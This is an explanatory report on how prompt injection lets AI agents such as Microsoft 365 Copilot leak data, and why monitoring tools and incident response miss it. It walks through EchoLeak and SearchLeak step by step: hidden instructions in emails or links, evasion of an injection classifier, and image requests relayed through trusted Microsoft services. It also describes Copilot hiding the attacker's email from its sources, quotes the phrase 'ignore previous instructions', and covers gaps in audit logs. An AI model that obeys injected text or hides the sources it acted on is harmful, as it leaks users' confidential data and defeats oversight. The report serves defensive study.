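# Why security monitoring and incident response struggle with prompt injection and data leaks in ordinary language

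## How security monitoring and incident response work, and what an attack in ordinary language changes

Security monitoring means collecting records of activity on an organisation's computers and searching them for signs of an attack. When the search finds something, incident response follows, which means finding out what happened, limiting the damage and getting systems back into service. Both developed to deal with intruders who guess passwords, plant malicious software or exploit programming errors, and the usual tools look for the traces they leave.

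Companies now also run AI agents, which are language models connected to email, files and other services so they can act as well as write. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be a polite paragraph in an email. If the attack works, the agent may send confidential data to an outsider using only permissions it already has. Exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation, then looks much like office work.

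### From log entry to alert

The central monitoring tool is security information and event management (SIEM) software, which copies logs into one store. Logs are the records that firewalls, laptops, servers and applications write about their own activity. Investigators can read them there without signing in to each machine, and the copy remains if an intruder wipes the log on a server. Coverage is often incomplete. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of a company that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that check who may log in) and therefore has no central record of activity on the other two.

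Products also log the same information under different names. One stores the address a connection came from as "src_ip", another as "sourceAddress", and their clocks may be set to different time zones. The SIEM parses each entry, copies its contents into common fields and converts its timestamp to a common time. A detection rule is a written condition on log fields that raises an alert when entries meet it. With common fields, a single rule can cover every source.

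Elastic, which makes a SIEM, publishes many of its detection rules. One of them, *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success*, looks for an intruder who tries common passwords against accounts on a Windows network. Windows records failed and successful logins as separate numbered event types. The rule groups these events by receiving computer and source address, and it matches when five failures and then a success occur within five seconds. It runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes of events, so successive searches overlap. To reduce false alarms, it skips anonymous logins, connections from a machine to itself, and failure codes that usually point to a misconfigured system. A company could write a narrower version that requires, say, twenty failures followed by a success from a country where the account has never logged in.

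A match produces a medium-severity alert, which an analyst investigates. Elastic's instructions tell the analyst to check what privileges the account has, whether the address is inside or outside the company, and which other alerts involved the same user or machine in the past 48 hours. The analyst may also ask the account's owner. An expired password on an automated service can set off the same rule. If the attack is real, the analyst isolates the machine it came from, resets the exposed passwords, runs a full malware scan and closes the route the intruder used.

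This rule is a correlation rule, because no single entry in it means much and the evidence lies in the order of several. Other rules work differently:

- A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack. The standards body NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the examples of a binary string in a virus and a particular set of keystrokes in NIST's *signature*, a glossary entry. A close relative compares addresses or file fingerprints in the logs with a list of known bad ones.
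- A threshold rule counts. Graylog's *Sigma Rules*, the documentation of another SIEM maker, has the example of ten failed logins from one address.
- A first-seen rule fires when a value turns up that has not appeared in the recorded history, such as the new country. Elastic's *Choose the right rule type* calls this type "new terms".
- Anomaly detection builds a statistical picture of normal activity and flags departures from it. Harang and Mell, in *Micro-Signatures*, treat this and signature detection as the two traditional halves of intrusion detection.

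Elastic recommends machine-learned anomaly detection for threats that an analyst cannot define with an exact pattern, which makes it the natural candidate for attacks in free text. However, it needs a stable baseline of normal activity, and every type of rule produces errors. Rules that are too loose produce too many false positives, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of "alert fatigue", in which staff overlook a real incident or respond to it late. If the rules are too strict, they miss attacks, and a team that relies on its alerts may assume it is safe because it sees none.

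Many companies add data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects or labels content to stop sensitive data from being used or sent without authorisation. This is roughly the definition in Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*. *Data Loss Prevention*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, divides the task into protecting data at rest (in storage), in motion (crossing a network) and in use (open in an application).

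### What responders do after the alert

NIST publishes the standard American guide to incident response, SP 800-61. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) wrote the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which replaced a version from 2012. They define an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an event that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break law or security policy.

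The 2012 guide divided incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That worked when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could finish handling most of them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues divide the work into six functions that an organisation performs all the time. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover incident response itself. Lessons feed back into all six functions as soon as someone learns them, without waiting for a post-incident review.

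Within Respond, analysts first establish the sequence of events and the root cause. Containment means preventing the incident from expanding. The guide's examples are quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network and halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). During eradication, responders remove what the attacker left behind or used to get in by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the vulnerabilities. During recovery, they restore systems from clean backups, install patches and change passwords.

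The definition of an incident easily covers an AI agent that leaks a contract, but the seven examples Nelson and colleagues list are older kinds of incident, and none involves an AI system. They include ransomware, phishing, a flood of requests from hijacked computers and a tampered software product. Nelson and colleagues say that methods change too fast for one static document to cover, so the omission is partly deliberate.

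### Why a language model can take data for an instruction

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agentic system as a language model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. In a typical design, ordinary software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the agent has fetched, and the model produces text in response. If that text is a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is done, usually without a person approving each step. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the task.

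The model therefore receives everything it works from as one stream of text. This reminds security engineers of SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading because databases treat commands and data differently. Programmers can send the two separately, in a parameterised query, and the database will then never run what was typed into the form. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and a sentence in a fetched document can influence that prediction in the same way as a sentence from the developer.

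Developers label the parts of the stream with markers for the system's instructions, the user's turn and the output of tools, and they train models to give some labels more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what the labels do inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each label in turn, and trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which label a passage had carried. Since the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers then gave it text whose style and label disagreed, its classifications followed the style. In one model, text that sounded like a user but carried the label for tool output still registered as about 88 per cent user text.

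They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of the attempts where the injected text registered least as a trusted role, and in 70 per cent of those where it registered most. This measurement predicted the outcome before the model produced its first token. However, in a separate test with a web page and a file of secrets, most of the models followed a plain injected command in only 0 to 2 per cent of tries, though one small model did so in 26 per cent. The models date from 2025, and rates on newer ones may differ. The pattern is still a problem for anyone writing detection rules, because it suggests that the injected text that most resembles a legitimate request is the most likely to succeed.

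Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, for instance by telling a chatbot to ignore its rules and print a confidential file. It is indirect when the instructions are in content that the model reads for someone other than the attacker. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening tool to approve it. The applicant never uses the tool, and the usual advice about not clicking on strange links doesn't help because the recruiter has done nothing careless.

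David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should limit what a successful attack can do, since they cannot count on preventing one.

### One email in the logs

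In an invented example, a company's purchasing manager has an assistant agent that is allowed to read the manager's mailbox and files and answer routine email. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's email account sends an ordinary-looking question about delivery dates. Further down the email, the attacker asks any assistant handling it to include other suppliers' quoted prices in the reply. When the manager asks the agent to deal with the morning's email, the agent reads the message, mistakes the attacker's request for part of its task, finds the price list and replies with the prices.

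| Time | Log | Entry | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:51 | Mail gateway | Message arrives from supplier | Known sender, no attachment, no links |
| 09:10 | Login service | Manager logs in | Usual laptop, usual country, correct password at first try |
| 09:12 | Agent service | Manager starts a task | The manager does this every morning |
| 09:12 | File store | Agent opens the price list | The manager may read this file, and so may the agent |
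| 09:13 | Mail server | Agent replies to supplier | Sending replies is the agent's job, and the supplier is an existing contact |

The login rule has nothing to match. A signature search finds no malicious file or known bad address, and the agent opened only one file and sent one message, far below any sensible threshold. A first-seen rule doesn't fire because the company has written to this supplier for years. It could have fired if the attacker had asked for the prices to be sent to a new address, but it would also fire whenever the agent wrote to a new customer. Anomaly detection might flag the access if the agent had never opened that file before, but an agent that helps with purchasing probably has.

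The five entries can be correlated because they share a user and fall close together, but together they show only that a manager logged in, asked for help and got it. The agent opened the price list because of a paragraph in the supplier's email, not because of the manager's request, and no field in these logs records that. An analyst who had the text of the email, the prompt and the reply side by side could see it at once. Many companies do not keep those texts, and a SIEM rule that only compares fields could not interpret their meaning. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a broadly similar attack, EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

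*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a chatbot that an attacker talks into revealing another user's data. In network traffic, the theft looks like any other request with status code 200, the web's standard code for success.

Attackers already hide behind legitimate activity by using a system's own administrative tools instead of malware, which security teams call "living off the land". To detect this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends SIEM baselines of normal behaviour. A baseline works less well for an agent, because its work varies from one request to the next. Guidance on agents from the Centre and its partners describes a compromised procurement agent that acts under a trusted identity, so its audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

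### What the established methods take for granted

Existing practice is still useful. The same agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their current frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Microsoft says in a post on incident response for AI that most of the fundamentals still apply, including clear command and stopping the harm before completing the investigation. The problems come from five more specific assumptions, usually unstated, in monitoring tools and response plans.

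1. An attack has a recognisable form. Signatures depend on this, and so do lists of forbidden phrases. David C warns against filters for wording such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Meghnagi and colleagues keep such patterns as a first line of defence and add classifiers that judge the intent of a text, along with checks on unusual behaviour.

2. Logs record what happened. Microsoft described a case in March 2026 in which an analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article and the link carries hidden instructions after the # sign. Browsers never send that part of a link to the web server, so the server's log cannot contain it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitored part of a system. Privacy settings that keep logging to a minimum narrow the record further, and the logs that do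 exist can be so long and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to extract.

3. The same input gives the same result. Responders are used to replaying an attack, watching it succeed, applying a fix and watching it fail. A language model may act differently on an identical prompt, because its output involves chance and because the surrounding context has changed. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators have to reconstruct events from stored interactions instead of running them again. One failed repetition is poor evidence that a fix works.

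4. A defect can be patched. Developers can close a particular route, for instance by stripping the hidden part of a link before it reaches the model. They have no equivalent of the parameterised query that would close all routes together. What remains is to rewrite the agent's instructions, add filters, remove permissions, or retrain or replace the model. Any of these can change how the system behaves elsewhere, so Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to rerun a standing set of tests after each one.

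5. A compromised machine can be unplugged. Isolating a laptop costs one employee an afternoon. Switching off an agent that answers customers or feeds other agents can stop a whole line of business, which is why Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to withdraw its access to a single service within minutes. In the example of the price list it is not even clear what to unplug. The manager's laptop is clean, the password is safe, and the supplier's email is still in the mailbox, where the agent can read it again tomorrow.

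## EchoLeak, the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI software, found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, can read an employee's mail, files and chats. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attack resembles our invented example of the purchasing manager's price list, except that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers needed another way to get the data out.

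Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public material without repeating it. According to the paper, Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, repairs had begun by April, and Microsoft deployed the full fix in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025.

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, also lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The two assessments differ because Microsoft counted a small risk that an attacker could alter data and judged that a flaw in one component exposed resources guarded by another. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June.

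### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, software searches the company's mail, files and chats and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. An attacker outside the company cannot talk to Copilot but can email an employee and wait until the employee asks a question for which the email looks relevant. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but does have to use Copilot.

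Search systems of this kind often represent each passage as a point in a space of meanings and retrieve the passages nearest to the user's question. A short email on one subject would be retrieved for few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email, which they expected the system to split into pieces. They gave each piece a heading on a different office subject, such as onboarding or leave, and put the same instructions under each heading. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" and reports that it worked for various topics, but gives no success rate.

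Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, so the email looked like a request from one office worker to another. Ravia says good training data for such classifiers is scarce.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions told it to pick the most sensitive item in its context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. A web server normally logs every address browsers request, so the attacker would only have to read the log. The context could include the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name.

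Copilot formats its replies in Markdown, a notation that the chat page turns into headings, links and images. Microsoft's filter removed external links in the usual format, which puts the address directly after the link's text. It missed links in a second Markdown format, which puts a short label after the text and the address on a separate line. This gap alone was enough for an attacker to steal data if the employee clicked the link.

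To avoid the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot write an image instead of a link, since a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page. The filter had the same gap for images. But the Copilot page also gave the browser a content security policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which it may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it.

But the list was long and covered every address under several large Microsoft domains. The researchers first found a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, that fetched content from any address it received, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a preview service at a Microsoft Teams address that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams fetched it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

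The email also asked the recipient not to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it listed. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen at most something like a broken image.

### What a company's own tools would have recorded

EchoLeak has no known victims, so there are no logs from a real attack to study. The table below is instead inferred from how each kind of tool works and from Microsoft's documentation. An endpoint agent here is monitoring software on a laptop, not an AI agent, and a web proxy is a server that relays and logs employees' web traffic.

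The answers depend first on encryption. A proxy can read full web addresses only if it decrypts the traffic, and Microsoft strongly advises customers not to decrypt Microsoft 365 traffic, whether with a proxy or with network DLP. It argues that the traffic is already trustworthy and that inspection can break Copilot's connection. The administration portal displays a warning when at least 30 per cent of requests from a location show signs of interception. The answers in the table apply to a company that follows this advice.

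The sample Copilot audit records in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* give the user, the time, the application and references to the files and messages that Copilot read, but only identification numbers for the prompt and the reply. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* quotes Microsoft as saying that the audit logs do not store the full text of either, which investigators must get from a separate tool.

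| Step | Mail filter | Endpoint agent | Web proxy | DLP tool | SIEM | Could a rule reasonably have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Sender, subject and size; no malware | At most, the mail program fetching messages | Connection to Microsoft | Incoming text with no company data in it | The mail filter's entry | Unlikely. A rule for long, repetitive emails would also catch newsletters |
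| Employee asks a question; Copilot retrieves the email and internal files | Nothing | An open browser or Office program | Connection to Microsoft | Perhaps the reading of a labelled file | Audit record with references to the email and files | No. Copilot combines outside mail and internal files all day |
| Model follows the email's instructions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new | Only if the injection classifier had caught the email |
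| Reply contains an image address with data in it | Nothing | Nothing | Encrypted reply from Microsoft | Nothing, unless it reads Copilot's replies | A message number, no text | No. The rule would have no text to read |
| Browser requests the image from Teams | Nothing | Browser connects to a Microsoft address | Name of the Teams server | Nothing | The proxy's entry | Only with decryption, and a reason to suspect this address |
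| Teams fetches the attacker's address | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No. The request leaves from Microsoft's servers |

The browser's request to Teams offered the best chance to detect the leak. A proxy that decrypted it would have logged an outside address, with company data attached, inside a request to a Microsoft service. However, a preview service exists to fetch outside content, so ordinary previews probably produce similar entries. An analyst could have limited a detection rule to requests from the Copilot page, but only after learning about the route. Microsoft had closed it before anyone outside the two companies could read about it. A DLP rule might have recognised a card number in the address, but would have been much less likely to recognise a sentence about a planned merger as confidential.

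A company can still look for old attempts by searching stored mail for the address of the Teams preview service. This might find the attacker's email, because the email had to tell Copilot which address to write. A mail filter could also have used that address as a signature after June 2025, but by then the signature was no longer much use.

Microsoft now documents an audit field that shows whether the classifier detected an injection in a particular file or email. An older version of Microsoft's page does not list the field, so companies may not have had it in early 2025. It would not have helped with EchoLeak, because the classifier let the email through.

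Some attacks leave even less evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. ShadowLeak's instructions also came in an email, but the agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. The victim's browser and laptop were not involved in the theft and may have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and, as with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims.

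### Scope violation and the lethal trifecta

Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. In Ravia's view, an email from outside the company has low privileges and should not gain access to internal data merely because a model reads both. This is another example of David C's confused deputy, here within a single prompt. Ravia wants a separate name for it because distinguishing stack overflows from other memory errors allowed engineers to build a specific protection against them.

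Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, is not convinced. Willison (2025) sees EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already known from a dozen products, and traces them all to the model's inability to distinguish text by its source. The term does give designers a way to check a system, by asking whether an instruction from outside concerns data from inside. That check would make a poor detection rule, because customers and suppliers write every day to ask for prices, dates and documents.

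In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak involved all three, so it is a fair test of whether removing one is enough to prevent the theft.

Copilot would have had nothing worth stealing without access to private data, but it would also have been of little use at work. A company could have withheld only its most sensitive files. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that organisations could use DLP tags or stop Copilot from drawing on external emails. This is hard to reconcile with Ravia's article for the same team, which says that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. DLP tags would presumably have kept tagged files out of the context but left everything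 else exposed.

Keeping external emails out of Copilot's prompts would have stopped this attack, because the model would never have received the instructions. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak then "fails by design", but in their table of defences they mark restricting Copilot to internal sources by default as failing against the automatic leak. The table is theoretical, and the argument in the text is more convincing. However, that argument concerns emails from unknown senders, and an attacker who has hijacked a supplier's account is a known sender. An assistant that cannot read suppliers' emails would be of little help to a purchasing manager.

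External communication was the easiest element to remove. The chat page could have stopped the automatic leak by loading images only from a few fixed addresses, provided none of them forwarded requests. It would also have had to block external links to stop the one-click version. Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict CSP would stop the automatic leak, but that egress monitoring, which looks for personal data or suspicious addresses in outgoing traffic, would miss it. Even with external communication blocked, the model would still have followed the attacker's instructions, so the employee might have received a distorted answer.

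It is hard to notice that an agent can communicate at all. A list of Copilot's tools would have included none for sending messages to outsiders, because that ability came from the browser that displayed its replies. *Trust No AI (2024)* describes an earlier flaw in the same product. In February 2024, a researcher found that an injected email could make Copilot fetch data from the inbox and hide it as invisible characters in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Security reported EchoLeak.

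Willison also considers external communication the easiest element to remove, and says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. In June 2026, OpenAI applied this idea in a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests ChatGPT can make. OpenAI says injected text can still affect the answers.

One argument for relying on better models instead is that EchoLeak worked on a product that Ravia says was built on GPT-4, now an old model. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that Anthropic commissioned a test of its programming agent, Claude Code, in 2026. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in "auto mode", in which software decides whether to allow an action. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that the mode could catch a malicious software package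 presented as a normal part of running a project's tests. The result is impressive, but the test covered 72 scenarios for a programming agent, so a company cannot assume that it carries over to an assistant that reads everyone's mail.

### Trusted addresses that pass data on

Microsoft's list of approved sites was weak because it allowed sites regardless of what they would do with a request. Willison's collection includes examples of the same problem at other companies.

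In September 2025 Noma Security reported a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received customers' details there. Two months later the security firm PromptArmor found that the approved list in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public service that lets anyone create an address and read every request sent to it. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed a subtler version of the problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers, and PromptArmor got it to upload the victim's files there under the attacker's account.

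A SIEM rule that compares destinations with a list of known bad addresses would have missed the upload to Anthropic and probably the requests to the old Salesforce domain. To catch the upload, a company would have needed to log which account the agent was using as well as which server it contacted.

Tighter rules about which addresses an AI can open help, but they can still leave gaps. Anthropic limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages Claude had already opened. This prevented Claude from inventing an address with data in it. In 2026, Ayush Paul got around the limit by building a site with one link for each letter of the alphabet and persuading Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. A DLP tool looking for the name would not have found it in any single request. Anthropic has since stopped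 allowing the tool to follow links from opened pages.

Microsoft had a similar leak in Copilot Cowork in May 2026. The agent could email its user without approval, and those emails could load external images when the user opened them. An attacker could use the image requests to obtain download links for the user's files.

### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026 the data security company Varonis published a new way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needs one click on a link to Microsoft's own website. The link opens Copilot's enterprise search, and its address contains the attacker's instructions where the search query should be. Copilot carries them out as if the signed-in employee had typed them.

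Microsoft defended against harmful formatting in Copilot's reply by wrapping the text in a code block, which makes a browser display an image instruction as plain text instead of loading the image. However, Microsoft applied the wrapping only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it requested the image before the wrapping took effect.

The page's CSP still blocked requests to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For image searches, Bing's servers fetch a picture from any address they are given, so Bing could relay the stolen data to the attacker, as Teams had in EchoLeak. In the demonstration, the attack stole the title of an email. Email titles often contain one-time security codes. Varonis says an attacker could also have used the victim's permissions to reach meeting details and files.

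Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, records no exploitation and lists no action for customers to take. It rates the flaw "Critical" but gives it a severity score of 6.5, partly because the victim has to click. This attack and EchoLeak both end with an image request through a trusted Microsoft service, and some web pages confuse the two.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
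|---|---|---|
| Catalogue number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Discoverer | Aim Security | Varonis |
| Public disclosure | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| Where the instructions were | In an email that Copilot retrieved | In a link to Copilot's search page |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link |
| How the image got past the output defence | A Markdown format that the filter missed | The browser loaded it before the defence ran |
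| Service that carried the data out | Microsoft Teams | Bing |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |

Microsoft has published little about what it changed in 2025. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot began stripping reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that patches reportedly added options to restrict external communications. Neither measure applies to instructions in a link that the employee clicks. It is unclear whether the code-block defence was part of the 2025 fix or separate.

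The list of approved sites seems to have changed less. The list Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but a year later the page still allowed a whole domain, including another service that would fetch any address. Varonis recommends that companies review such lists for services that do this. Only Microsoft can do that for Copilot, but companies that build their own agents can check their own lists.

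Excluding external emails from Copilot's prompts or labelling them as untrusted, two defences proposed after EchoLeak, would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. Varonis had already found the same technique in the personal version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that it still worked in the enterprise version.

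SearchLeak, by contrast, left more for a detection rule to match. Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot search links whose query contains web-page code or instructions to put data in an image address. Few employees would type either into a search box, so false alarms should be rare. A mail filter could apply the rule to incoming links, which ordinary anti-phishing tools let through because the address is Microsoft's. If the link arrived through WhatsApp, the company would see the query only in traffic that Microsoft advises it not to decrypt.

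## Copilot's missing audit entries and ignored confidentiality labels

The table of what a company would have recorded during EchoLeak depends on Copilot's audit record naming every email and file Copilot read. The record did not reliably do this for at least part of 2024 and 2025. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot would summarise a file without the audit log naming it. In January 2026 customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails whose confidentiality labels should have kept them out of its answers.

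Both failures came from faults in Microsoft's own software, not from prompt injection. But anyone investigating a prompt injection in Copilot would use the same audit log, and a company that labels its confidential data expects the labels to limit what an attack can reach.

### Files that Copilot read without naming them

When an employee opens a file in SharePoint, the audit log normally records a "FileAccessed" event. If the employee instead asks Copilot to summarise the file, the log records a CopilotInteraction event, which names the file in its AccessedResources field. Korman thinks this is the right design, since the employee never opened the file directly. But it leaves only that record to connect the employee with the file.

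That field was empty until Microsoft began filling it in the spring of 2024, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024).

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Korman found the problem. On 4 July 2025, while generating audit entries to test a feature Pistachio was developing, he noticed that some were missing. He then found a way to cause the gap on purpose. The log named a file when he asked Copilot to summarise it, but omitted the file if he also asked Copilot not to link to it. This worked on any file, including those he had never used with Copilot. Since Korman first ran into the problem by accident, other employees had probably caused gaps in their companies' logs without knowing it.

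Accounts differ slightly on what remained in the log. Korman calls the log empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an event without the file's name. If heise online and Office 365 for IT Pros are right, an investigator could still have seen when the employee used Copilot, but not which file it read. None of the accounts explains the cause. The behaviour suggests that Microsoft's software filled in the field from the links in Copilot's answer rather than from the files Copilot had opened.

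Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year before Korman. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reported from Bargury's Black Hat talk in August 2024 that attackers could use Copilot to extract data "without producing logs". Anyone who followed the talk could have used the method for the next twelve months.

Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros then asked Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record named the files. This was a single test of one phrasing, which had previously kept files out of the audit record.

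The fix did not restore the missing names. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competitor. If the log has no record of Copilot reading a document before the fix, an investigator cannot conclude that the employee never saw its contents. The investigator also cannot count the missing entries, because they left no trace in the log. If the company kept the text of old conversations, it could fill some of the gaps, since a summary of a secret plan is good evidence that Copilot read the plan. But somebody would first have to suspect the right employee and search that person's conversations.

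The flaw also makes the evidence from an attack like EchoLeak less certain. Copilot left EchoLeak's email out of the sources it listed. If the audit record depended on those sources, it might have omitted the email too, and that record was the one log entry that could have connected the attacker's message with the stolen data. This is only a possibility, because Korman demonstrated the flaw with a file, not an email.

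### Why Microsoft issued no CVE and told no customers

Korman reported the flaw immediately. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although the report's status page still listed Microsoft's engineers as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft gave him the date of the fix and permission to publish on 18 August.

When Korman asked for a CVE number, Microsoft replied that it assigns them when customers need to take action to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's policy. According to heise online, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. It made the promise after a master key for its Azure cloud was stolen.

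Microsoft then gave a different reason, which was that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", below the threshold. Korman accepts that this follows the policy but disagrees with the policy. Microsoft's later treatment of SearchLeak is consistent with the same rule. That flaw also required no action from customers, but it was rated critical and received a number.

On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers either, and he reports no separate reason for this. The argument that customers had nothing to do is weak here, because they still have work to do after a flaw in a log is fixed. Korman gives the example of organisations that are covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and may rely on the log to show who has seen patients' records. If told, they could have stopped treating the old entries as complete, even though they could not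 repair them.

### What a SIEM can do with an incomplete source

A SIEM would not have filled the gap, because it would have received copies of Microsoft's records with the same file names missing. Microsoft's own SIEM, Sentinel, gained a connector for Copilot in February 2026. *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel* (Lowe, 2026) explains that the connector copies Copilot's records from Microsoft's audit log so that analysts can write detection rules for them. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes a similar arrangement for a competing product, which also gets its Copilot data from Microsoft.

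A SIEM can sometimes detect missing log entries by comparing two sources, for example when the mail gateway logs a delivery but the mail server has no matching entry. It can also raise an alert when a machine stops sending logs. Neither method would have worked here, because Copilot's records kept arriving and reading a file through Copilot produced no ordinary FileAccessed event to compare them with.

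Suppose a company had a rule that raised an alert when someone used Copilot to read more than twenty confidential files in an hour. If an employee asked for summaries without links, the rule would have counted none of the files. A rule that flagged Copilot records that listed no files would have caught these requests, but also every request to polish a paragraph or explain a spreadsheet formula.

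A company can find such gaps by testing the log itself. Somebody performs a known action, waits, and checks whether the right entry appears. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, did this with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how its researchers changed an agent's settings in August 2025, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. They found no entries for four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation said it logged:

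- changing how users sign in to the agent
- changing the settings for a separate log of the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other employees
- publishing a new version

Together these gaps could have hidden an entire theft. Someone with editing rights could have removed the agent's sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the changed version. An outsider could then have questioned the agent anonymously. Microsoft creates CopilotInteraction records only for signed-in users, so the outsider's questions would have left no such record. Datadog reports no case of this.

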